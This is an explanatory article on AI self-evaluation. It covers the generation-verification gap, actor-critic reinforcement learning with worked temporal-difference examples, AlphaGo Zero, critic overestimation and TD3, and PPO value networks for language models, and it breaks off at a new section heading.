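# Can AI systems judge the quality of their own outputs? Actor-critic learning, generative adversarial networks and language-model self-critique

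## What does it mean for an AI system to judge its own output?

An AI system judges its own output when it produces something, such as a move in a game, an image or an answer to a question, and then gives it a score or a verdict. The part that produces the output is the generator, and the part that scores it is the evaluator. Sometimes developers train the two as separate programs side by side, and sometimes a single model plays both roles in turn. The best-developed evaluators are the critic in actor-critic reinforcement learning, the discriminator in a generative adversarial network (GAN), and the language model that assesses its own answers. Researchers care about them because a system that could reliably tell its good outputs from its bad ones could discard the bad ones, repair the mediocre ones and learn from the best, without a person grading them.

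The idea looks circular. If a system can recognise a good answer, why didn't it give that answer at once? The explanation depends on how these systems produce outputs, which requires a few terms to describe.

### How a model produces an output

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns an input such as a photograph or a passage of text into an output. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the ones its developers want. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. In a process called sampling, a program generates an answer by drawing one word or fragment at random according to those probabilities, adding it to the text, and running the model again, repeating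 these steps until the answer ends.

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The system acts, the environment returns a number (the reward), and training raises the probability of actions that led to a high total reward. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A language model can be trained this way too. Its actions are the fragments of text it writes, and the reward might be 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else.

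### Why the best answer need not come first

Because generators sample their outputs, they can answer the same question differently on each try. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates. On many questions, some tries are right and others are wrong. Suppose a model solves a certain problem one time in ten. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of twenty is right is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The remaining task is to pick out a correct answer from the twenty.

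The evaluator does not have to be very good to help. Take 100 answers of which 40 are right, and an evaluator that accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. It lets through 32 right answers and 18 wrong ones, so 64% of the accepted answers are right, up from 40%. An evaluator that accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate would leave the figure at 40%. All that selection needs is a difference between the two rates. (The gain in average quality from filtering a model's outputs in this way is the generation-verification gap.)

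Drawing more samples does not improve the evaluator, though. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proves that a selector with no information about which of the possible situations it is in cannot beat chance in all of them, however many samples there are. Voting among the samples does not avoid this limit. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that a vote settles on the model's most common answer, so when that answer is wrong, extra samples only make the vote more likely to select it.

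A model can usefully judge an answer it has just written partly because judging is a different task from writing, even when the same weights do both. As it writes, the model commits to the opening words before it has produced the rest, and it can go wrong at every further fragment. It can then judge the answer with the whole text in front of it, and may need to give only a yes or a no. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) offers this difference as a plausible reason why language models often check facts better than they recall them.

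The premise of the puzzle has also weakened, since many recent models no longer answer "at once" but first write out a long stretch of reasoning, where they do some of their checking. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) searched models' answers for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", and found them in 96% of outputs from the Qwen3 family and 73% from the DeepSeek family, against 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Such phrases are at best a rough sign of checking. Still, Lu and colleagues hypothesize that a model that has already checked its work while answering has less to gain from a separate check afterwards, which seems reasonable.

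### When checking is easier than producing

Anyone with pencil and paper can confirm in a minute that 83 × 97 = 8051. Finding the two factors from 8051 alone takes much longer, because one has to try many candidates. The difference grows with the size of the numbers. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the example of two 1000-digit primes. A computer can check a proposed pair in a split second, but recovering the pair from their product is practically impossible. The P versus NP question, still open in computer science, is whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Most specialists expect the answer to be no.

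Kalai and colleagues prove something similar for language models, using statistics in place of computing time. Their argument turns any language model into a judge: call a piece of text valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold, and an error otherwise. Then test this judge on a half-and-half mixture of valid texts and randomly chosen plausible errors. The result is

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

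where err is the share of the model's own outputs that are errors, err_iiv is the share of test items that the judge gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of plausible errors, and δ is a measure of poor calibration that Kalai and colleagues expect to be small after initial training. For birthdays the ratio |V|/|E| is tiny, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If the judge errs on 20% of items, then, the generator errs on nearly 40% of its outputs or more.

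This supports the intuition that producing is harder than judging, but it is weaker evidence for self-evaluation than it might seem, because the errors in the test are random. The errors a model has to catch in its own work are those to which it assigned enough probability to write them, and a judge that relies on the model's probabilities will tend to accept them.

### When it is not

Evaluation can also be harder than generation, as a variation on the factoring example shows. It is easy to produce a large number that is the product of exactly two primes by picking two primes and multiplying them. But to check whether an arbitrary large number has this property, there may be no better way than to factor it. Generation is easier here because the generator can choose a convenient case, while the evaluator has to handle any number it is given.

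In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) relate the difficulty of producing and checking answers to how many correct answers a question has. If there is only one, anyone who can produce it can check a proposed answer by comparing the two, so checking is never much harder than answering. When there are many, producing one gets easier, but telling correct answers from incorrect ones may still be hard. It can also be easy, as with odd numbers, which are infinite in number but can be recognised by their last digit.

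Everyday tasks fall all along this range. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* puts sudoku at the easy-to-check end and the sum of two 900-digit numbers in the middle, because checking the sum takes about as much work as doing the addition. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. A long informal proof is also hard to check, because one false step invalidates it and the evaluator has to follow every step, including those the writer skipped as obvious. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of step-by-step checking on open-ended mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4 marked the vast majority of steps "correct", whichever model had written them.

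Sources disagree about whether judging is easier than generating in creative and open-ended writing. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues that the judge's advantage over the writer is especially large there, because a writer must find something both good and new while a reader only has to react to it. The paper presents this argument as an informal sketch, and concedes that verdicts in such domains are approximate, so selecting by them raises the expected quality without guaranteeing a good result. *Natural Language Generation* (2025) holds that evaluating text is now in many cases as hard as generating it, since very different translations, summaries or replies can be equally valid. Both could be right, because preferring one story to another is easier than writing either, but giving a story a score that other competent readers would accept may still be hard.

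How well a model recalls or recognizes a fact depends on how often its training text contained that fact. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT-5.4, at low reasoning effort, about the scores of NBA basketball games from around 2013. It produced the right score 50% of the time but accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of false ones, so it was clearly better at recognizing scores than at recalling them. When the training text has too little about a subject, a model can do neither, and it has nothing to check its guess against. For winning lottery numbers, the models were not reliable at both tasks for any year between 2002 and 2024.

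In one comparison, checking answers kept little advantage over producing them on ordinary test questions. Chandak and colleagues tested Qwen models of several sizes on MMLU-Pro, a broad examination of academic knowledge, and on hard competition problems from the MATH set. Scores for checking and producing were close, and the smaller models were worse at checking. A model earned credit for a question only if it accepted the right option and rejected every wrong one. A more lenient standard would have favoured checking more.

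### What stands behind a verdict

The phrase "judging its own output" doesn't specify whether the evaluator shares weights with the generator, what training signal the evaluator learned from, or what quantity its score estimates. Because of these differences, two evaluators can both return a score of 0.9 and deserve very different amounts of trust.

In actor-critic learning, one network, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, predicts how much future reward will follow from a given situation or action. In a GAN, the discriminator network estimates whether a sample is real or came from the generator. A self-critiquing language model reads an answer it has just written and produces a written critique, a verdict of right or wrong, or a score.

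Only the language model necessarily uses the same weights to produce and judge its output. A discriminator normally has its own weights, and a critic may share some with the actor. Shared weights tend to lead to shared mistakes. If the weights encode a wrong date, the model will tend to write that date and then approve it. Lu and colleagues compared judges across 37 models and found that a judge from a different model family improved results more than a model's checks on itself. But networks with separate weights can still make the same mistakes if they learned from the same flawed data.

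Evaluators differ in where their information about quality comes from. An external signal is information about quality from outside the model, such as a reward from an environment, real data, an answer key, the result of running a program, or a human label. Critics learn from rewards, and discriminators learn from real samples. A language model learns to judge from the text it trained on, together with any human ratings or checked answers its developers used later. An external signal can also be supplied at the moment of judging, and the effect is large. Chandak and colleagues had language models grade another model's answers to the MATH problems, and measured agreement with the true grades on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights, reached 0.72 when it saw only the question and the answer, and 0.98 when it also saw the correct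 answer. A model with only 1.7 billion weights reached 0.97 when shown the correct answer, well above DeepSeek-V3's score without it.

Ground truth is the actual quality or correctness of an output, independent of the system's opinion. An evaluator nearly always returns a proxy score, a number that stands in for ground truth and usually rises and falls with it. The critic predicts reward, so its score measures success only as well as the reward does. The discriminator estimates how closely an output resembles real data, but a perfectly lifelike photograph can show an event that never happened. When a language model labels an answer "correct", the label may reflect little more than how closely the answer resembles correct answers the model has encountered before. Bay and Yearick point out that even test results are a proxy for a program's correctness, because wrong code can pass a finite number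 of tests.

### What a verdict can change

The mildest use of a verdict is to select an output. The generator produces several, the evaluator scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. A bad evaluator can waste the effort or pick a worse output than a random draw would, but it can only choose from what the generator produced.

A verdict can also guide the revision of a single output. The language model writes an answer, criticises it and rewrites it. This is called intrinsic self-correction when the same model does every step with no external signal. Unlike selection, revision can produce answers that were not among the original samples, but it can also turn a right answer into a wrong one.

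The most ambitious use of an evaluator's score is to change the generator's weights. Developers may train the generator on the highest-scoring outputs or use the score as the reward in reinforcement learning. The reward is called verifiable when the score comes from a mechanical check, such as comparison with a known answer. Training on a mistaken score affects more than the answer that was scored, because it makes similar answers more likely on questions the evaluator has never seen. If the generator and the evaluator share weights, the same update also changes the evaluator.

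A survey by Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, covers similar ground under the headings of data selection, inference refinement and model optimisation. It uses "self" loosely, counting any process that runs repeatedly without continuing human supervision, even when separate reward models, teacher models or verifiers do the judging. A closed loop, in which every label, reward and critique comes from the model being trained, is a much stricter condition, and success under the looser definition is not evidence that a closed loop would work.

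## How does the critic in actor-critic learning judge the actor's choices?

A reward often arrives long after the action that earned it. A chess player can lose on move 60 because of a mistake on move 20, and the result doesn't show which move was at fault. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. A system that learns only from final results has to make every move of a won game more likely and every move of a lost game less likely, so it needs many games to tell good moves from bad ones. A critic predicts at every step how much reward is still to come, so a rise or fall in the prediction right after an action gives immediate evidence about that action.

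### The 1983 pole-balancing system

Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983), in *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*, built an early learner of this kind that had to balance a pole hinged to a movable cart by pushing the cart. Its only feedback was a failure signal when the pole tipped past a critical angle or the cart hit the end of its track. A fall can result from a push many steps earlier, so the task is a small version of the credit problem.

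The system had two simple neuron-like units. The associative search element chose the pushes, and the adaptive critic element learned from the failure signal to evaluate the situation from moment to moment. These evaluations gave the search element far more to learn from than occasional failures. If a certain lean had usually ended in a fall, the critic predicted a worse outcome as soon as the pole reached that lean, and the search element could learn immediately from the push that led there.

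This pole existed only in simulation. Jervis and Fallside (1992), in *Pole Balancing on a Real Rig Using a Reinforcement Learning Controller*, connected the controller to a physical pole, and the controller's performance again improved as it learned. They describe the balancing as a by-product of the controller learning to avoid the cost signal that followed a fall.

Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program already learned from changes in its own predictions. Sutton developed the critic's learning rule in his 1984 dissertation, and by 1988 he was calling this family of methods temporal-difference learning.

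### One step of the algorithm

In modern notation, s is the current state, a is the action, r is the reward that follows and s' is the next state. The critic estimates the value function V(s), which is the total reward to expect from s onwards if the actor keeps choosing actions as it does now. Later rewards usually count for less, because a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps later counts about 35% as much as an immediate one.

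The total from s is the next reward plus the discounted total from s'. If the critic's predictions are accurate, then, V(s) equals r + γV(s') on average. The temporal-difference error is the amount by which a single step departs from this:

δ = r + γV(s') − V(s)

A positive δ means that the step went better than the critic predicted, and a negative δ means that it went worse. The simplest actor-critic algorithm repeats five operations:

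1. The actor draws an action a, with the probability π(a|s) that its policy assigns in state s.
2. The environment returns the reward r and the next state s'.
3. The program computes δ.
4. The critic moves its prediction for s towards what happened: V(s) becomes V(s) + αδ, where α is a small step size.
5. The actor changes its weights by βδ∇log π(a|s), where β is another small step size.

The expression ∇log π(a|s) is the direction in weight space that raises the log-probability of action a fastest. Multiplying it by δ makes the action more likely when the outcome was better than the critic predicted and less likely when it was worse, in proportion to the size of the difference.

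Suppose V(s) = 5, the action brings a reward of 1, V(s') = 6 and γ = 0.9. Then δ = 1 + 0.9 × 6 − 5 = 1.4. With α = 0.1, the critic's prediction for s rises from 5 to 5.14. Suppose also that the actor had two equally likely actions and uses the softmax formula to compute their probabilities from one adjustable preference score per action. With β = 0.1, the chosen action's score rises by 0.07 and the other's falls by the same amount, which raises the probability of the chosen action from 50% to about 53.5%.

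These updates pass credit for a late reward back to earlier states. Suppose a chain has three states, A, B and C, and the only reward is 1, received on leaving C. Let γ = 1 and α = 0.5, with all predictions starting at 0. On the first run only V(C) changes, to 0.5. On the second run the step from B to C produces a positive δ, since C now has a value, and V(B) rises to 0.25. On the third run V(A) rises to 0.125. The actor can now learn from a choice made at A, two steps before any reward appears. Moving credit back one state per run is slow, so many versions use eligibility traces, which are fading records of recently visited states that let each δ update all those states at once.

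The target r + γV(s') contains one of the critic's own predictions, so the critic learns partly from itself. The reward r ties those predictions to feedback from the environment. If the reward were always zero and γ were below 1, the only predictions consistent with the rule would be zero everywhere, whatever values the critic started with.

### Why the actor learns from a difference

An actor can also learn without a critic. In the REINFORCE algorithm, which Ronald Williams introduced in 1992, the program plays an episode, computes the total reward G that followed each action, and changes the weights in proportion to G∇log π(a|s). On average, this is the policy gradient, the direction in which a small change of weights raises expected reward fastest. Individual samples can be far from the average, but subtracting a baseline b(s) from G often brings them closer.

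The baseline can be any number that depends on the state but not on the action chosen. It leaves the average alone because its own expected contribution is zero:

Σₐ π(a|s) b(s) ∇log π(a|s) = b(s) Σₐ ∇π(a|s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0

The first step uses the identity π∇log π = ∇π. The second uses the fact that the action probabilities always sum to 1, whatever the weights, so the gradient of their sum is zero.

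Subtracting a suitable baseline from the return makes the gradient samples less noisy. Suppose two actions are equally likely, and the first always returns 101 and the second 99. For the preference score of the first action, ∇log π is +0.5 when the actor picks that action and −0.5 when it picks the other. Without a baseline, the gradient samples are +50.5 and −49.5. Their average, 0.5, is correct, but any single sample is nearly all noise. With a baseline of 100, the samples are 1 × 0.5 and −1 × −0.5, which both equal 0.5. A badly chosen baseline can increase the noise. For example, a baseline of −100 gives samples of +100.5 and −99.5. The critic's V(s) is a natural choice because it estimates the average return from s.

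Konda and Tsitsiklis (2003), in *On Actor-Critic Algorithms*, also favor keeping a critic because a method with only an actor estimates each new gradient independently of its past estimates, and so accumulates no knowledge about the environment. A critic carries over information from earlier episodes, which stays useful as long as the policy changes slowly. They add that a method with only a critic may approximate the value function well but still lack a reliable guarantee that the resulting policy is near the best one.

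### Advantage, bias and variance

Write Q(s,a) for the expected total reward after taking action a in state s and following the current policy from then on. The advantage of the action is

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

The advantage, A(s,a), measures how much better action a is than the actor's average choice in state s. If the critic's values are exact, the expected δ after taking a in s equals A(s,a), so each δ is a one-sample estimate of the advantage.

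The critic's values are seldom exact. An error in V(s), which serves as a baseline in δ, may add noise to the actor's updates, but it doesn't bias their average direction. An error in V(s') does bias it, because the next state depends on the action. If the critic overrates the states that a poor action leads to, δ is too high whenever the actor takes that action, and training makes the action more likely.

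One remedy is to rely less on V(s') and more on rewards that have actually arrived. The program can wait two steps, or twenty, before it uses a prediction for the rest. The longer it waits, the less the critic's errors matter, but the more the estimate depends on chance events and on the actor's later random choices. Generalised advantage estimation blends all these waiting times with one adjustable number λ between 0 and 1:

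Â = δ₀ + (γλ)δ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …

where δ₀ is the error at the step in question and δ₁, δ₂ and so on are the errors at the steps after it. With λ = 0 only δ₀ remains, which has low variance but takes on the full bias of the critic's next prediction. With λ = 1 the intermediate predictions cancel, and what remains is the actual discounted return minus V(s). This has no bias from the critic but has high variance.

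If the next two errors in the earlier example (δ₀ = 1.4, γ = 0.9) are −0.6 and 0.2 and the episode then ends, the estimated advantage is 1.4 with λ = 0, about 1.17 with λ = 0.5 and about 1.02 with λ = 1. Which estimate is closest to the true advantage depends on how good the critic is and how noisy the environment is, so developers usually have to tune λ.

### Judging an actor that keeps changing

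V(s) depends on the policy, which changes as the actor learns. For example, a corridor might have two doors, with a reward of 10 behind the left door and nothing behind the right. If the actor picks the left door 10% of the time, the correct value of the corridor is 1. Once it picks the left door 90% of the time, the correct value is 9. If the critic still predicts 1, the actor is learning from an evaluation of a policy it no longer follows.

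Konda and Tsitsiklis proved that the combination can work if the critic learns on a faster timescale than the actor. In their analysis, both step sizes shrink over time, but the actor's shrinks fast enough that its ratio to the critic's goes to zero. For example, step sizes of 1/k for the actor and 1/k^0.6 for the critic, where k counts the updates, would meet their conditions. The actor's step would be about 1/16 of the critic's after a thousand updates and about 1/250 after a million. The policy then changes so slowly relative to the critic that the critic's predictions have time to catch up.

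Their setting differs a little from the algorithm above. It minimises average cost per step instead of maximising discounted reward, and the actor multiplies the critic's estimate of Q directly by ∇log π, so δ trains only the critic. Later proofs cover actors that learn from δ. The analysis also shows that the critic doesn't have to learn all of Q. Each component of the policy gradient is a weighted sum, over all pairs of states and actions, of Q times the matching component of ∇log π. Any part of Q that is orthogonal to all those components adds nothing to the sum. An actor with 100 weights therefore needs only a 100-dimensional projection of Q, even if the number of possible states is enormous.

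The theorem requires that every action have a probability above zero in every state, that the policy vary smoothly with its weights, and that the actor be able to get from any state to any other under every policy it might adopt. The critic must also be linear, meaning that for any given policy its estimate is a weighted sum of fixed features, and those features must be able to express every component of ∇log π. Most critics in current use are neural networks, which are not linear in their weights, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

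The theorem guarantees that, for a critic with λ = 1, the gradient repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to zero, with probability 1. For any chosen threshold above zero, a critic with λ below 1 but close enough to it will make the gradient repeatedly fall below that threshold. A gradient of zero means that no small change of weights gives a first-order improvement. This can happen at the best policy or at a mediocre one surrounded by worse ones, and the theorem doesn't guarantee the best policy or any particular speed.

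When the critic learns faster than the actor, the algorithm resembles policy iteration, a classical method that evaluates a policy fully before improving it. *Actor-Critic or Critic-Actor?* (2022) reverses the speeds, which makes the algorithm resemble value iteration, another classical method. The paper proves that this version converges and reports that it performs about as well as ordinary actor-critic learning. The convergence proofs seem to depend on one of the two learning slowly enough for the other to keep up.

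### What the critic's score means

The score V(s) forecasts future reward under the current policy. A low score can therefore mean that the state is bad or that the actor handles it badly. The corridor was worth 1 when the actor usually took the wrong door, although a better actor could have collected 10 from there.

The temporal-difference error, δ, is even more relative, because it compares the outcome with the critic's prediction. Once the critic has learned to predict the results of an actor's play, δ is near zero whether that play is excellent or dreadful, so δ alone can't distinguish a master from a beginner.

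The forecast also covers only what the reward measures. In the pole-balancing task, a pole that wobbles for an hour and a pole that stands upright for an hour both avoid the failure signal, so an accurate critic would rate them equally. If the sensor that detects a fall jammed, failures would no longer produce a penalty, and the critic would in time predict no penalty for a pole lying flat. That prediction would match the signal perfectly, and the critic has no other source of information that could show the signal is wrong.

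The critic gets a steady supply of corrections, which a language model judging its own essay usually lacks. Each reward tests a prediction about the states the actor is currently visiting. The critic can still be badly wrong, especially about actions the actor has rarely tried, but in ordinary online learning the actor will try some of them and the environment will return a result.

### AlphaGo Zero

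The best-known example of how far this kind of self-evaluation can improve a system comes from the board game Go, where the reward is about as trustworthy as a reward can be. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that started from random play and learned only from games against itself. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, explain that the motive for this approach was that human knowledge may be too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable.

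One neural network has two outputs, called heads. The policy head serves as the actor and gives a probability for each move. The value head serves as the critic and predicts, as a number, whether the player to move will win. Before every move, the program runs a tree search of 1,600 simulations. Each simulation follows a line of play from the current position, favouring moves that have scored well so far and moves that the policy head rates highly but the search has seldom tried. When a simulation reaches a position new to the search, the network evaluates that position, and the program averages the value into the score of every move on the path. After the last simulation, the program chooses its move according to how often the search visited each one.

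After each game, the rules determine the winner, and training adjusts the value head to predict that winner from the game's positions. The search usually picks much stronger moves than the policy head does alone, so training also adjusts the policy head to imitate the search's choices. The improved network makes the next search stronger, which gives the policy head better moves to imitate.

This closely resembles actor-critic learning, with two differences. The value head learns from final results instead of from its own later predictions, and the policy head learns to imitate the search instead of following δ∇log π. The value head still shapes the policy, because the search explores a move more when it leads to positions with high values.

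In the first run, the program played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. After 36 hours it overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0 under the time controls of the Lee Sedol match, using 4 of Google's specialised processors against AlphaGo Lee's 48. A second run with a larger network lasted about 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting program beat AlphaGo Master 89 games to 11. AlphaGo Master had the same architecture and learning algorithm but had started from human games, and it had won all 60 of its online games against the strongest professionals.

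Most of the program's advantage over its predecessors depended on looking ahead and evaluating the positions its search reached. Silver and colleagues rated the players on the Elo scale, where a gap of 200 points corresponds to a 75% chance of winning. The full program reached 5,185. The network alone, always playing the move that the policy head rated highest, reached 3,055, slightly below AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion in 2015.

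Silver and colleagues compared a network that shared weights between actor and critic with separate networks trained on the same games. The combined network predicted moves slightly less accurately but predicted winners better, and it raised playing strength by about 600 Elo points. They credit this gain partly to faster computation and more to the network having to learn a common representation for both tasks. Training also corrected the critic's predictions using each game's result, a signal from outside the network.

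Another comparison is consistent with the idea that a critic's score is relative to a policy. A network trained on human games predicted the winners of games between human professionals better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, yet the self-taught AlphaGo Zero beat the human-trained player within the first 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero's value head had learned to predict who wins when AlphaGo Zero plays both sides, not who wins when two people play.

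The program needed no human games, but its training relied heavily on information from outside the network. Silver and colleagues gave it perfect knowledge of the rules, which it used to simulate moves and to score finished games. They also tested each new version of the network in 400 games against the best version so far, and used it to generate further training games only if it won more than 55%. Both the training labels and the choice of version depended on game results, which the network could influence only by playing better.

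The program's own evaluation replaced the rules in deciding the winner only when the program resigned. To save computation, it resigned games that it evaluated as clearly lost. To limit mistaken resignations, Silver and colleagues turned resignation off in 10% of the games and played them to the end. They measured how often the program would have resigned a game it could have won, and set the resignation threshold automatically to keep that rate below 5%.

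## What happens when the critic is wrong?

When the critic misjudges a state, training can push the actor in the wrong direction. In the earlier example, with r = 1, γ = 0.9 and V(s) = 5, the critic valued the next state at 6, so the temporal-difference error δ was +1.4. If that state is really worth 3, δ should have been 1 + 0.9 × 3 − 5 = −1.3. Training therefore made the action more likely when it should have made it less likely. With a step size of 0.1, the critic's estimate of V(s) also rose to 5.14 when it should have fallen to 4.87.

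In online learning, a mistake like this often corrects itself. The actor now visits the overrated state more often, and the rewards it collects there lower the estimate from 6 towards 3. Once the estimate drops below about 4.4, δ turns negative and the action becomes less likely again. However, the actor's choices depend on the critic's scores, and therefore on its errors. If the errors were unrelated to those choices, they would mostly just slow learning down.

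### Why the errors lean upwards

Choosing the option with the highest score favours options whose errors happen to be positive, so the winning score tends to be too high even when each score is right on average. Suppose two actions are both truly worth 0, and the critic independently scores each one +1 or −1 with equal chance. The higher score is −1 only when both are −1, which happens one time in four, so it averages 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. The bias grows with the number of options, and with ten such actions the highest score averages 0.998.

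Q-learning, which has a critic but no separate actor, tends to overestimate values because its training target contains the highest estimated value among the next actions. In *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) showed that actor-critic methods can have the same bias even without taking an explicit maximum. They studied actors that output one definite action, such as the force to apply at each joint of a robot, with a critic that estimates the action's value, Q(s,a). Training shifts the actor's output in the direction that raises the critic's estimate fastest.

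Their proof compares this shift with an ideal one that follows the true Q. If both shifts are small enough, the actual shift leads to at least as high an estimated value as the ideal one, because it is chosen to raise the estimate, while the ideal shift leads to at least as high a true value as the actual one. So if the critic doesn't underrate the policy that the ideal shift would produce, its estimate for the policy that training actually produces will be at least as high as that policy's true value.

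"Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods" measured the critic's bias in DDPG, then a leading actor-critic algorithm, on two simulated walking robots. It compared the critic's average estimate over 10,000 states with the average discounted reward the actor actually collected over 1,000 episodes. The critic's estimates were clearly too high.

Errors also spread backwards, because the critic's target for one state includes its prediction for the next (a practice known as bootstrapping). With γ = 0.9, an overestimate of 0.5 in one state adds 0.45 to the target for the previous state and 0.405 to the target for the state before that. Errors made at different steps accumulate. If every update leaves an estimate 0.5 above what its target should be, the values in a very long task end up 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5 too high, or 50 too high with γ = 0.99.

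The actor then makes the critic's errors worse. When the critic overrates a poor action, training makes that action more common, and the critic's next estimates are of a worse policy. Fujimoto and colleagues tested the actor's effect by varying how quickly the critic's targets changed. The estimates settled at similar values at any speed when the actor was fixed, but fast-changing targets made them diverge when the actor was learning from the critic.

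### The lower of two estimates

Their remedy is an algorithm called TD3, which trains two critics from different random starting weights. Both learn from the same target,

y = r + γ min(Q₁(s',a'), Q₂(s',a'))

where a' is the action that the actor would take in s', plus a little random noise. The noise stops the actor from exploiting a narrow spike in the critic's estimates. TD3 also updates the actor only once for every two updates of the critics, a practical version of the two learning speeds in Konda and Tsitsiklis's proof.

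If the target uses the lower of the two critics' scores, an overestimate enters it in full only when both critics make it. In the example with two worthless actions, suppose the actor picks whichever action the first critic scores higher, and the second critic's errors are independent of the first's. The first critic's score for the chosen action averages 0.5 and the second's averages 0. The lower score is +1 only if both are +1, which has probability 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8, and −1 otherwise. It therefore averages 3/8 − 5/8 = −0.25, which makes the target too low.

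Using the second critic's score alone would give exactly 0 here. An older method, Double Q-learning, does this, but it needs critics with independent errors. Critics that learn from the same stored experience tend to share some errors, and Fujimoto and colleagues found that Double Q-learning reduced the overestimation without removing it.

A critic that underestimates an action's value can be preferable to one that overestimates it, because the actor avoids actions with low scores, so its errors spread less through the policy. But an actor that avoids a good action because of a low score gathers little of the experience that would correct the score. *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (2021) treats underestimation as a problem too and adds a correction to the TD3 algorithm.

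Taking the lower of two critics' estimates made a large difference to TD3 on three of four simulated robots, over ten runs of a million steps each. Without it, TD3's average return fell from 4,185 to 850 on the four-legged Ant, from 4,565 to 2,579 on Walker2d and from 3,305 to 1,837 on Hopper, but rose slightly on HalfCheetah, from 9,533 to 9,793. TD3's large lead over standard DDPG on HalfCheetah came mostly from better settings, since DDPG with the same settings closed most of the gap.

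### When no new experience arrives

Sometimes developers can't let a half-trained system act, because a mistake could injure a patient or wreck a machine. They instead train it on a fixed set of recorded steps, a method called offline reinforcement learning. The system can't try an action and see the result during training, so it loses the correction that online learning depends on.

A critic might be trained on a log from a warehouse robot that always drove at between 1 and 2 metres per second and did better the faster it went. The critic may extrapolate this trend and give a very high value to 4 metres per second, and the actor will then learn to choose that speed. If the robot were learning as it drove, it would soon tip over on a corner, and the penalty would lower the estimate. The log contains no driving at 4 metres per second, so no update compares the estimate with a result.

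The critic's errors about speeds missing from the log also distort its estimates for speeds the log covers. The target r + γQ(s',a') uses the action a' that the actor now prefers, so it includes the unfounded value of driving at 4 metres per second. Further training on the same log can make the estimates worse. Using two critics helps only where they disagree, and both may extrapolate the same trend.

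The usual remedies keep the actor close to the recorded actions or train the critic to give low values to actions missing from the data. Both make the system less likely to choose an untried action, even when that action is better than any in the data.

### A critic for unfinished text

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an actor-critic algorithm from 2017, became a standard way to train language models with reinforcement learning. The state is the question plus the text written so far, the action is the next fragment of text, and the reward usually arrives only after the last fragment. The critic, usually called a value network in this literature, learns to predict the final reward from each partial text. It typically starts as a copy of a language model, with the output layer replaced by one that gives a single number.

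If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the ideal score for a half-written solution is the chance that the model will finish it correctly. Suppose a line of algebra lowers that chance from 0.6 to 0.2. With γ = 1, the usual choice for language models, δ is −0.4, so training makes the model less likely to write that line.

PPO also limits how far one batch of estimates can move the policy. With ρ for the new probability of a fragment divided by its old probability, and  for its estimated advantage, training maximises the average of

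min(ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Â)

where "clip" holds ρ between the two limits. If ε = 0.2 and  is positive, raising the fragment's probability by more than 20% gains nothing further. This contains the harm from a single wrong estimate, but an error that recurs in batch after batch can still push the policy a long way.

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) tested how well such critics score intermediate reasoning. They took partial solutions to MATH competition problems by the language model DeepSeekMath 7B and had the model finish each one 256 times. They used the fraction of correct endings as the true value. The share of the critic's predictions within 0.05 of that value started low and rose to about 65% during training.

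The critic did much worse at comparing steps. Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic gave the best one its highest score. For most of training, it did little better than chance, which is one in five. Its errors also grew towards the end of a solution, even though the text contains more evidence by then. The researchers suspect that the critic had memorised typical openings and generalised poorly to the more varied steps that follow.

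The standard diagnostic, explained variance, had shown nothing wrong. It measures the share of the variation in outcomes that the critic's predictions account for, and it was between 0.7 and 0.9. One likely reason it missed the problem is that a critic can score well by telling easy problems from hard ones, which doesn't help in choosing between two next steps in the same problem. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also notes that each critic's explained variance comes from its own policy's runs and depends on how much their outcomes vary, so a critic with a higher figure is not necessarily more accurate.

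Kazemnejad and colleagues' method, VinePPO, replaces the critic with sampling. At each reasoning step, the model generates nine continuations, and their average reward becomes the value estimate. Each round of training took up to twice as long as with PPO for a 7B model and up to five times as long for a 1.1B model, but VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the total time for the larger model and one third for the smaller. Both models are small by current standards, and their solutions are short. Sampling nine continuations at every step would require far more computation for reasoning that runs to tens of thousands of tokens.

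### Scoring answers against their group

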